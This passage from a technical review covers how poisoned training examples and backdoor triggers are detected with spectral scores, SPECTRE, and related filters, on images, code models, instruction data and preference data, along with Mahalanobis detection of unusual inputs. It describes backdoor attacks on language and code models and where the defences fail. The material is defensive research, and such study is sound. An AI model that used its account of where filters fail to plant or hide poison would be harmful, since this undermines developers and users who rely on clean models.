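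There is some evidence that robust estimation can work on real data. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their outlier filter on genetic data from Europeans, whose top two singular vectors roughly reproduce a map of Europe. A few corrupted samples ruined the map, and the filter restored it. They also warn that a direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often deleted no outliers because its thresholds were too cautious, so they had to tune them on data.

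Later work has made robust covariance estimation faster and, when poison is rare, reduced the number of examples it needs. *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* (2020) brought the running time close to that of an ordinary covariance estimate, but it still needs about d²/ε² examples and suggests that no efficient method can avoid the d². *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) avoids it when ε is well below 1/√d. Its algorithm then needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d, where earlier efficient methods needed εd². With 4,096 dimensions and 0.5% poison, that means thousands of examples instead of about 84,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

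Their algorithm has two drawbacks for a defender. It fails catastrophically once ε reaches about 1/√d, which is 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions and 10% for 100. It also guarantees the variance in every direction only to within 50%. In the toy case, an estimate of 2 for the first axis and 1.5 for the second would meet that guarantee, but whitening with it would give both axes a variance of about 2 and hide the poison again.

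### Scoring outliers that lie in several directions

After whitening with the clean covariance, if a direction has a variance clearly above 1, outliers must be causing the excess. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, wanted a score that uses all of these directions. The spectral score uses only one, so it misses outliers at right angles to that direction. The squared length of the activation uses every direction equally, including the many that contain only ordinary variation.

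Their quantum entropy (QUE) score weights each direction by its excess variance. The formula below is a variant from Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, which applies the score to backdoors. Let z be a whitened activation with k coordinates, S the covariance of all the whitened activations, λ₁ the largest eigenvalue of S, and I the identity matrix:

QUE score = zᵀQz / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I)/(λ₁ − 1))

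Here tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, and exp is the matrix exponential, which keeps the eigenvectors of a matrix and replaces each eigenvalue x with eˣ. If yᵢ is the projection of z on the i-th eigenvector of S, the score is a weighted average of the squared projections:

QUE score = (w₁y₁² + … + w_k y_k²) / (w₁ + … + w_k), where wᵢ = exp(α(λᵢ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1))

The parameter α sets how strongly the score favours directions with excess variance. At α = 0, all the weights are 1 and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α grows towards infinity, the top direction gets all the weight and the score becomes the spectral score. At α = 4, the value both groups of researchers recommend, the top direction has weight e⁴, or about 55. A direction with half as much excess variance has weight e², or about 7, and a direction with none has weight 1. The score is named after quantum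 entropy, which measures how widely the weight is spread over directions. Q/tr(Q) gives the best trade-off between this spread and the variance captured.

Suppose an attacker uses two triggers, and there are 100 whitened directions. The first trigger shifts 3% of the examples by 5 along one axis, and the second shifts 2% of them by 5 along another. These shifts raise the variance along the two axes by about 0.73 and 0.49, so the top singular vector points almost exactly along the first axis, and the second group gets about the same spectral scores as the clean examples. The squared length separates neither group well. It averages 125 for both poisoned groups, but about 5% of the clean examples exceed that, which is about as many examples as were poisoned. The QUE score at α = 4 weights the two axes by about 55 and 15. Fewer than 1% of the clean examples then score above an average member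 of the second group, and almost none score above an average member of the first.

Dong and colleagues compared the scores on artificial data, word vectors and CIFAR-10 images with dead pixels. QUE did better than either extreme over a wide range of α, and on the artificial data its lead over the spectral score grew with the number of outlier directions. But they assumed a suitable whitening was available. For the CIFAR-10 test, they computed it from about 5,000 fresh images, which a defender with only a contaminated set would not have.

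### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues combined the two ideas, using the filter to estimate the clean covariance and the QUE score to rank the whitened examples. Their method, SPECTRE, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activations for one label, as for the plain spectral score.
2. Centre the activations and keep only their projections on the top k singular vectors.
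3. Run the robust filter on these k coordinates to estimate the clean mean and covariance.
4. Whiten all the examples with that estimate.
5. Compute each example's QUE score with α = 4.
6. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the upper limit on poisoned ones.
7. Train a new network on what is left.

Step 2 is a compromise because each label has only about 5,000 images, far too few for a robust estimate in the full space of 4,096 activation coordinates. If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction that contains the poison, as keeping one direction would in the 2% toy case. If k is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean activations have heavy tails, which the filter treats as contamination. SPECTRE needed k to be at most about 55 against one attack and at least 85 against another.

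The defender doesn't know which value of k will work, so Hayase and colleagues try different values. For each k, they run SPECTRE, compute the covariance of the examples it keeps, whiten the whole set with that covariance, and take the average QUE score. They choose the k with the highest average. A high average suggests that SPECTRE removed the poison, because poisoned examples score high when the covariance is nearly clean, but are masked when they remain in the kept set and inflate it. Over all the attacks in this comparison, this rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case, close to what the best possible choice of k would achieve. Fixing k at 100 removed 86.8% on average and only 4% in the worst case.

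The defender also uses the same average to identify the attacker's label, by choosing the label where it is highest. This choice was correct for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time. It saves a lot of clean data, because the defender deletes examples from one label instead of all ten. But the rule always chooses exactly one label, so it would miss a second poisoned label, and it would delete clean images if there were no attack.

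Step 3 takes the most computation. The obvious implementation builds a matrix with k⁴ entries, which is 100 million for k = 100. Hayase and colleagues avoid storing this matrix by computing only its products with vectors, which makes the code several orders of magnitude faster.

### How much more poison it finds

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, using pictures of trucks labelled "deer" as the poison. Some attacks used coloured pixels as triggers, and others used faint periodic patterns. In some cases the attack split the poison into groups, each with a different trigger, and combined all the triggers at test time. Splitting the poison spreads its signature over several directions, which makes it harder to detect with the plain spectral score.

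The table compares SPECTRE with the spectral score and with activation clustering. Each method deleted the same number of images, but the researchers gave clustering an advantage by specifying which of its two clusters held the larger share of poison. Each of the last three columns gives the number of poisoned images removed and the attack success after retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Spectral score | Clustering | SPECTRE |
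|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471; 0.4% | 375; 82.0% | 500; 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103; 88.0% | 54; 90.4% | 249; 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0; 83.4% | 11; 84.2% | 122; 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147; 97.0% | 204; 96.3% | 486; 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 0; 36.7% | 35; 91.4% | 241; 0.0% |
| One periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19; 97.6% | 151; 98.7% | 493; 0.4% |
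| One periodic pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 0; 91.6% | 16; 88.9% | 123; 0.0% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in every row, and the retrained networks still classified 92.5% to 93.5% of ordinary test images correctly. It failed to find very small amounts of poison, such as 15 images, but the attack hardly worked in those cases.

The attack success figures are noisier than the counts, because the researchers retrained only once for each defence. With three pixels and 250 poisoned images, the spectral score removed no poison, yet attack success fell from 90.8% to 36.7%. The spectral score also did worse here than in Tran and colleagues' original 2018 tests, where it removed all 250 poisoned images in one attack on the "deer" label. Here it missed 147 of 250. Its performance depends heavily on the attack and the network, so a defender shouldn't expect the 2018 results to carry over.

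SPECTRE also did well against clean-label attacks. In one version, the attacker slightly distorts pictures of deer so that the network has to rely on the trigger. With 125 such images, the spectral score removed one, clustering removed 17 and SPECTRE removed all 125. The researchers did not retrain networks for these attacks, so the evidence is limited to these removal counts.

Tests with parts of the method switched off show how much the robust estimate matters. With one pixel and 250 poisoned images, the QUE score found 131 of them without whitening, 203 after ordinary whitening, which uses the covariance of the whole set, and 249 after robust whitening. With two periodic patterns and 125 poisoned images, it found none without whitening or with ordinary whitening, and 124 with robust whitening. The score found all 125 distorted deer with either kind of whitening, so ordinary whitening can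 be enough, but the defender can't know in advance when it will be.

The choice of score also mattered. With 500 single-pixel images, the spectral score left 118 of them in place even after robust whitening, while the QUE score left none. With 62 images split between three triggers, the squared length left 22 and the QUE score left 5. The 500 images varied strongly in many directions even though they shared one trigger, and this variation pulled the top singular vector 36° away from the line between the clean and poisoned means. The rarer poison stood out in only one direction despite its three triggers. The number of triggers is therefore a poor guide to α, and a value in the middle is safer than either extreme.

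SPECTRE's results were less consistent on other pairs of classes. With a single trigger, it removed at least 94% of the poison in all 18 runs. With three triggers and 125 poisoned images, it removed none of the deer labelled "automobile", none of the frogs labelled "bird" and one of the dogs labelled "cat". Even with 500 poisoned images, it removed 374 of the planes labelled "truck", but the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned examples before the layer SPECTRE uses, so their activations there no longer differ in a way that whitening could amplify.

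### A proof that robust whitening matters

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) gave the first theoretical analysis in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. In their setting, each participant sends the central server only the average activation of its examples with the suspect label, and the server uses SPECTRE to decide which participants to exclude.

The theorem assumes that clean and poisoned activations are both Gaussian, that the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction, and that the number of activations is of order d²/ε³. If the gap between the means, measured after whitening with the clean covariance, exceeds a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), then filtering cuts the poisoned share from ε to about εᵐ. Here ξ is below 1 and bounds the poison's variance relative to the clean variance. The defender can choose an arbitrarily large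 m, but a larger m requires a larger constant.

For rare poison, this condition is much weaker than the one in the lemma behind the plain spectral score, where the gap had to grow with 1/√ε. Going from 5% poison to 0.1% multiplies the required gap by 7 in the lemma and by about 1.5 at most here. The new theorem also compares the gap with the normal variation along that direction, whereas the lemma compares it with the largest variation in any direction. Part of the improvement comes from assuming Gaussian data, which rules out the heavy tails that the lemma allows.

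Wang and colleagues also construct a case where the alternatives fail. The clean activations vary widely in every direction but one, and the poisoned examples all lie at a single point along that one. Without whitening, the top singular vector is almost at right angles to the poison, so the poisoned examples project near the centre. The filter then deletes only clean examples, which raises the poisoned share. Whitening with the covariance of the whole set gives every direction variance 1, as in the 2% toy case but with more dimensions, so the top singular vector is arbitrary and, in a high-dimensional space, nearly at right angles to the poison.

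Both the theorem and the counterexample for ordinary whitening use the limit of infinite α, where the QUE score is just the spectral score after whitening. At α = 4, the score also depends on length, and in Hayase and colleagues' tests ordinary whitening found part of the poison in most attacks. The proof therefore shows that skipping the robust estimate can fail completely, but not how often it does. The experiments in the same paper are also far from the theorem's conditions. Each round had 50 participants and the server kept 32 dimensions, so with 15% of the participants malicious, d²/ε³ is about 300,000.

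Filtering with SPECTRE can also fail when training is repeated. With 15% of participants malicious, Wang and colleagues trained one network for 1,200 rounds and filtered the updates with SPECTRE in every round. Attack success still reached 99% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and 76% on CIFAR-10, because a few malicious updates slip through each round and the network gradually learns the backdoor from them. They reduced attack success to 0.7% on EMNIST and 1.4% on CIFAR-10 by training a second network on only the filtered updates, stopping it early, and consulting it whenever the main network predicts the suspect label. The problem affects developers who keep adding new data, not those who clean a dataset once and train once.

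### What the user has to supply

The defender still has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. As with the plain spectral score, a limit that is too low leaves some poisoned images in the data, and one that is too high removes clean ones. In three attacks that Hayase and colleagues examined, deleting more images than had been poisoned removed little additional poison, so most of the extra images deleted were clean.

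The limit also affects the covariance estimate, because the filter's stopping rule depends on it. At low poisoning rates, a higher limit lets the filter stop at a larger departure from Gaussian behaviour, so more of the poison can stay in the estimate. A very generous limit can weaken the whitening as well as waste data. No limit helps if poison makes up half or more of the label's examples, since the filter then has no clean majority to recover.

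The second requirement is enough examples for the number of directions kept. A covariance matrix with 100 dimensions has 5,050 distinct entries, about as many as a CIFAR-10 label has images, and the filter also has to estimate how products of these coordinates vary. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per label, so a defender would have to keep far fewer directions and could lose the one containing the poison's signature. When there are too few examples, the filter still returns a covariance, with no sign that the estimate is bad. The best available check is to plant a known backdoor in a copy of the data, at the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack still works, and count how many of the planted examples the method removes.

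## Cleaning the training data of text and code models

Spectral cleaning works almost unchanged on a text classifier, such as one that labels film reviews positive or negative, because the developer can still examine one label at a time. But most language and code models learn to produce sequences of words, and their training sets may contain nearly as many different outputs as examples. The developer must then decide which examples to compare, which activations to use, how many directions to score and how many examples to delete.

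Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted the method to this situation. They trained models on large collections of Java and Python functions to predict a function's name from its code. Their triggers were dead code, lines that never run and so don't change what the function does. A fixed trigger was the same line every time, while a grammatical trigger was a random combination of conditions and messages. In some attacks, the target output was always the name "create entry". In others, it was the correct name with "new" in front, so the poisoned examples did not share an output.

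### Grouping the examples

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had no labels to group by, so they scored the whole training set together. This makes the poison a smaller share of the examples being compared. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, for instance, the share would fall from 9% to 1%.

A mixed dataset also has natural subtopics, which can add more variance than the poison. Suppose 30% of the functions in a dataset are unit tests, and their activations lie 4 away from the rest. They add 0.3 × 0.7 × 4² = 3.36 to the variance along the line between the two groups. Poison at a rate of 1% and a distance of 10 adds only 0.99, so the top singular vector would point toward the unit tests, and the method would delete mostly those. The poison would have to lie more than 18 away to add more variance than the unit tests.

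A developer can remove some of this variance by first grouping the examples by task, source or programming language. If the attacker has targeted one task, grouping by task also raises the poisoned share within that group. But each group must be large enough to estimate the top direction reliably, and poisoned examples must still be a minority in it.

### Using several singular vectors

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi instead changed the score. They added up the squared projections on the top k singular vectors:

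top-k score = y₁² + y₂² + … + y_k²

(They take the square root, which gives the same ranking.) Their reason was that dead code changes a program's structure, so its effect may spread over many directions in the activations. The image experiments had used single pixels and tiny shapes.

Extra directions can also help when the poison has only one direction but natural variation is larger. In the earlier toy case with 2% poison, the ordinary spectral score ranked the examples at random. With k = 2, clean examples score about 5 on average and poisoned ones about 101. Unlike robust whitening, adding directions doesn't require an estimate of the clean covariance. But each extra direction also adds ordinary variation to every score, and with all directions included, the score is the squared length of the activation.

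In several of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's attacks, the method found little of the poison at k = 1 and much more at higher values, though the improvement was not steady. They settled on k = 10. By contrast, *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) reports that for CodeGen, a code-completion model with 350 million parameters, using 2, 5, 7 or 10 singular vectors did not significantly improve precision over using one. The triggers in that study were mostly comment lines, such as licence notices, which may have had a simpler effect on the activations than dead code.

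### Choosing the activation

A sequence model produces activations for every token, and many code models have both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi compared the encoder's summary of the whole input with the decoder's context vectors. A context vector is a weighted mix of encoder activations that the decoder uses to write one output word. Each example has several context vectors, so they gave the example the highest score among them.

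They tested seq2seq, which reads code as a series of tokens, and code2seq, which reads paths through the code's syntax tree. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that the method removed from the Java data with k = 10.

| Target output | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Seq2seq, encoder | Seq2seq, context vectors | Code2seq, encoder | Code2seq, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed name | Fixed | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 0% | 64.5% |
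| One fixed name | Grammatical | 1% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 34.2% |
| One fixed name | Grammatical | 5% | 99.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 96.0% |
| "New" plus correct name | Fixed | 5% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 12.9% | 96.7% |
| "New" plus correct name | Grammatical | 5% | 98.6% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 93.0% |

Neither choice was better for both models. The encoder output probably did badly in code2seq because it is a plain average over all the paths, most of which don't contain the trigger. If a trigger shifts the activations of 5 tokens out of 100, the average over all 100 shifts by only a twentieth as much, which cuts the variance the trigger adds by a factor of 400. Averaging also reduces random variation between tokens, but not a difference in topic that affects every token.

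A decoder-only model such as CodeGen has no encoder output, so *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* averages the last layer's activations over all tokens. It splits long files into chunks and gives each file the score of its highest-scoring chunk. With about 2% of the data poisoned, deleting 3% of the training data removed at least 80% of the poison in all but one type of attack. Removing all of it was much harder, and in one attack would have required deleting 85% of the data.

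The activation the developer chooses has to depend on the part of the example that the attacker changed. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested an attack with no trigger. Each training example paired a task description with Python code, and the attack replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job. Improta fine-tuned three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5) on 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned, and computed spectral scores from the encoder output.

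The scores worked poorly. When 5% of the data was poisoned, they found at best 28% of the poisoned examples, and 14% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. When 20% was poisoned, these figures were 25% and 50%. When nothing was poisoned, the method flagged about a tenth of the data. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known unsafe patterns, did better and found 58% of the poisoned examples when 5% of the data was poisoned.

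But the encoder in these models receives only the description, which the attack left unchanged. At best, its activations could show that a task was the kind the attacker tended to choose. The experiment is therefore a reason to be careful about copying a standard setup, but it doesn't show whether activations computed from the code itself would have revealed the poison.

*From Theory to Practice* (2025) applies a spectral filter to the examples in a language model's prompt, using activations from a small, separate sentence encoder. This encoder never trained on the poisoned examples, so the filter can only detect text that already produces unusual activations.

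### How many examples to remove

Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples (1%) are poisoned, and the developer removes the usual 1.5%, or 150 examples. Recall is the share of the poisoned examples that the method removes, and precision is the share of the removed examples that were poisoned.

| Examples removed | Poisoned examples among them | Recall | Precision | Clean examples lost | Poisoned examples left |
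|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 100% | 67% | 50 | 0 |
| 150 | 90 | 90% | 60% | 60 | 10 |
| 150 | 50 | 50% | 33% | 100 | 50 |
| 1,500 | 90 | 90% | 6% | 1,410 | 10 |

Precision cannot exceed 67% here, even with a perfect ranking. Accuracy is misleading for this task because a method that flags nothing is 99% accurate. The method in the third row misses half the poisoned examples and still classifies 98.5% of all examples correctly.

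Even with high recall, a large dataset can also retain enough poison for the attack to work. In the code2seq test with a grammatical trigger and one fixed name, the method removed 96% of the poison at a 5% poisoning rate, but about 1,000 poisoned examples remained, and the attack still succeeded 31.6% of the time after retraining. As Souly and colleagues found for larger language models, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

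### A systematic test of the settings

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked whether changing these settings would improve results. The task was to write one-sentence summaries of Python functions from the CodeSearchNet dataset. Every poisoned example had the same target summary, "This function is load from the disk safely."

They used fixed triggers, grammatical triggers and adaptive triggers, which rename variables in a way that depends on the original code. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data with each type, which gave nine attacks. Without a defence, all nine succeeded 100% of the time. Against each attack, they tested every combination of seven values of k (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 and 50), activations from two models (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and two deletion rates (10% and 15% of the data). The 252 combinations took 1,260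 hours of computation on Nvidia A100 chips.

The table compares attack success after retraining under the usual setting (k = 10, with deletion of 1.5 times the poisoning rate) and the best setting they found.

| Trigger | 1% poison: usual / best | 5% poison: usual / best | 10% poison: usual / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
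| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, and that the best one lowered attack success by 41.67 percentage points on average. Their figures show a drop in only five attacks, and the average includes a sixth with no change. Over all nine attacks, the average drop is about 28 points. The best settings are also an optimistic benchmark, because the researchers found them by retraining and measuring attack success, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

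The value of k mattered most when poison was rare. At the 1% rate, attack success averaged 98% with k of 3 or less and 11% with k of 10 or more. This is consistent with the geometry, since a weak signature is more likely to rank below several natural directions of variation. Le and colleagues recommend a small k at the 5% and 10% rates, but the evidence is weak. Attack success averaged 76% with a small k and 82% with a large k at the 5% rate, and 90% and 92% at the 10% rate. These differences are well within the reported uncertainty, and most settings failed at these rates whatever the value of k.

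Deleting 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78% to 67%. When poison is rare, most of the deleted data is clean. For example, deleting 10% of the data at a 1% poisoning rate removes at least nine clean examples for every poisoned one. The cleaned models still produced summaries of about the same quality.

The best source of activations depended on the attack. CodeBERT's worked better against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5's against adaptive ones. Natural differences between functions, such as length, also affected which poisoned functions the method missed. With CodeBERT at the 5% rate, the missed functions were longer, averaging 164 tokens compared with 126 for those it found. With CodeT5 at the 10% rate, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 41 tokens compared with 120.

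### Choosing settings without knowing the poison

Le and colleagues recommend comparing settings by negative predictive value, the share of retained examples that are clean, because this takes less compute than retraining a model for each setting. Across all experiments, its rank correlation with defensive success was 0.76, compared with 0.31 for recall.

Negative predictive value, the share of retained examples that are clean, is useful to researchers who planted the poison themselves, but a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned cannot compute it. Part of its advantage over recall comes from comparing attacks of different sizes. If ε is the poisoning rate, R the recall and r the share of data removed, the poisoned share of the retained data is ε(1 − R)/(1 − r). For one dataset and a fixed number of deletions, ε and r are constant, so the setting with the highest recall also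 has the highest negative predictive value.

One suggestion for developers without labels is to estimate the poisoning rate from the model's test score. If the test data come from the same contaminated source, a poisoned model scores higher because it reproduces the attacker's sentence on the poisoned test examples. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, the clean model scored 17.7. Poisoned models scored about 26 at the 10% rate, 21 to 22 at 5%, and 17.4 to 19.5 at 1%. The suggested rule is to use a small k if the score is far above published results for the same task, and a large k otherwise.

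This rule needs a contaminated test set and a comparable published score, and it cannot distinguish 1% poison from none. The large gap at higher poisoning rates also depends on the attacker using one fixed sentence. A developer could find that sentence more easily by counting identical summaries, since it would stand out if it appeared in 1% of the dataset. Neither check would work as well if the attacker varied the output.

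Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, at the 1% rate, assuming they knew this rate. Raising k from 10 to 50 reduced attack success from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger. Attack success for the fixed trigger stayed at 100%. For the grammatical trigger, the published share of clean examples in the retained data was the same at both values of k, so it is unclear whether better filtering caused the improvement.

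### Instruction and preference data

Developers use instruction data, which pair requests with good responses, to fine-tune a language model to follow requests. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Published tests of the spectral score on instruction data are hard to find, and the closest recent work uses other filters.

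In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on question-answering data containing 10% poisoned examples, which taught the model to add a malicious link to its answers. One defence they tested, CUBE, clusters hidden representations. On the WebQA dataset, it found all the poisoned examples, but its published scores imply a precision of only about a third, so it deleted roughly two clean examples for every poisoned one. Their own method examines the gradient, which describes how training on one example would change the model. It also found all the poisoned examples, with a precision of 54% to 58%. It computes "spectral entropy" from the singular values of each example's own gradient rather than from the covariance of many activations.

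The CUBE result suggests that hidden representations can reveal poison in instruction data when the poison is plentiful and every poisoned response ends the same way. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes a harder case where about 1% of the examples promote the attacker's content on one task and contain no trigger. A typical attack uses 10 poisoned examples. Grouping by task could help. If the targeted task makes up a tenth of the data, the poisoned share in its group rises from 1% to 10%, but ten examples are still very few for finding a direction among thousands.

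Filtering by the text alone can also leave a backdoor almost intact. *SafeTune* (2026) filtered fine-tuning data for models that write hardware designs, using the meaning and structure of each example. Attack success fell only from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in another.

Preference data pair a preferred response with a rejected one, and developers use them to train a model to give responses that people like. According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier attacks worked by adding 0.5% poisoned pairs or swapping the preference in 0.3% of pairs, and most research has demonstrated attacks rather than ways to detect them. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) calls detection ineffective against poisoned preferences.

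Swapped preferences raise the same problem as Improta's attack, because swapping changes neither response and so leaves no trace in their separate activations. A developer could instead subtract the rejected response's activation from the preferred one's. If these differences have mean m in clean pairs, they have mean −m in swapped pairs, so the two means differ by 2m. This is a geometric derivation rather than an experimental result. The signal would also be weak. If 0.3% of pairs were swapped, they would add only 0.012‖m‖² to the variance along m, which is less than the ordinary variance in that direction unless the ordinary standard deviation is below about 0.11‖m‖.

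## Scoring new inputs by Mahalanobis distance

The operator of a deployed network has to judge each new input as it arrives. A single input cannot add variance the way a group of poisoned examples does, so the top singular vector does not help. But the operator usually has trusted data, such as the network's training set, and can compare the new input's activation with the activations from that data. Lee and colleagues designed their 2018 detector for this situation. It works on any trained image classifier without changing it.

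### The 2018 method

The basic score takes four steps:

1. Run the labelled training images through the network and record each one's activation h at the last layer before the output.
2. For each class c, average the activations of its images to get the class mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each activation the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix, Σ, from all the results together.
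4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

score = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c)

A high score means the input is far from every class. The classes share one covariance because there are too few examples to estimate a separate one for each. With 512 coordinates, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, far more than the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class. The simple fit also makes it easy to add a class later. Lee and colleagues added classes without retraining the network, by computing each new class's mean and averaging its covariance into Σ.

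They then added two refinements. The first slightly changes the image before scoring it. If d(x) is the score of image x, the detector computes

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d(x))

and scores x′ instead. The gradient ∇ₓ d(x) gives the effect of each pixel on the distance, so this formula moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction brings the image closer to its nearest class. The change helps because it typically lowers the distance more for normal images than for unfamiliar ones, as Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, explain.

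The second refinement uses a weighted sum of scores from several layers, each with its own means and covariance. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images better than the last one. To get the weights, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell normal from abnormal examples. With both refinements, the detector has to compute a gradient for every layer it uses, so scoring an image takes several times as much computation as classifying it.

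### The link to softmax, and its limits

Lee and colleagues justified the score by a connection with softmax, the formula that most classifiers use to turn their final activation into class probabilities. Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and the shared covariance Σ, and that a fraction β_c of inputs belong to class c. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given the activation h is proportional to

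β_c · exp(−½(h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c))

Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is

P(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c, b_c = −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes k. This is exactly the softmax formula.

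The derivation shows that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to softmax probabilities, but the converse does not hold. If the density of each class has the form g(h) · exp(w_c · h + a_c), with the same function g for every class, Bayes' rule also gives a softmax. The Gaussian is only one choice of g. A classifier can therefore fit its training labels perfectly with activations that are far from Gaussian.

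The term that cancels is the most useful one for detection, because it grows as an activation moves away from all the classes at once. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores w_c · h + b_c. With ten classes, these differences involve at most nine directions. If the activation has 512 coordinates, it can move any distance in the other 503 directions without changing the probabilities.

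Lee and colleagues supported the Gaussian assumption by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, which was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. However, the shared term cancels in this comparison too, so the result shows that the class means are well separated but gives little information about the shape of the classes.

### How much the result depends on tuning

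The best-known result comes from a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the out-of-distribution images. The table gives the share of these images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. ODIN, an earlier method, also perturbs the image but scores it with softmax probabilities instead of a distance.

| Score | House numbers detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
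| Highest softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain score missed almost half the house numbers despite an AUROC of 0.939. Either refinement alone raised detection above 90%, but both need tuning. Lee and colleagues chose ε from 11 values and fitted the layer weights using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 house numbers. The 96.4% therefore comes from a detector tuned on examples of the anomaly it had to find. The plain Mahalanobis score, like the softmax probability, needed none.

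An operator often has no examples of future anomalies, so Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on adversarial examples, which are normal images altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. They produced these with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only the training images and the network. The next table compares the two kinds of tuning for the same type of network.

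| Normal images | Outside images | Detected, tuned on outside images | Detected, tuned on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (everyday objects) | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

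Lee and colleagues concluded that their method keeps its performance when tuned without outside images. This is nearly true for two rows of the table and clearly false for the three CIFAR-100 rows. The method still detected more than softmax or ODIN in every row under the same tuning, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures.

Tuning a detector on the wrong kind of anomaly can make it worse than leaving it untuned. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the detector on house numbers and tested it on images from other outside datasets. For the CIFAR-100 network, AUROC on LSUN fell from 0.982 to 0.434, so the detector tended to rank LSUN's scenes as more normal than the normal images. When they tuned it on TinyImageNet instead, AUROC on LSUN was 0.984. An operator who doesn't know what anomalies will appear cannot tell in advance which result tuning will produce.

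The detector also did well at finding adversarial examples. On the CIFAR-10 network, after tuning on FGSM alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.939 against a much stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, but only 0.781 against another attack, DeepFool. These attacks were designed to fool the classifier, not to keep the distance low. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed several earlier detectors fairly easily.

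### Signal in directions the classifier ignores

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that the score works for the reason Lee and colleagues gave. A softmax classifier takes the inner product of an activation with each class's weights, so the activation's direction matters more than its length. The activations of each class also tend to spread outwards from the origin along their own line, and one shared covariance cannot describe classes that spread in different directions. In a small digit classifier with a two-dimensional last layer, the ellipse given by the shared covariance visibly failed to fit the classes.

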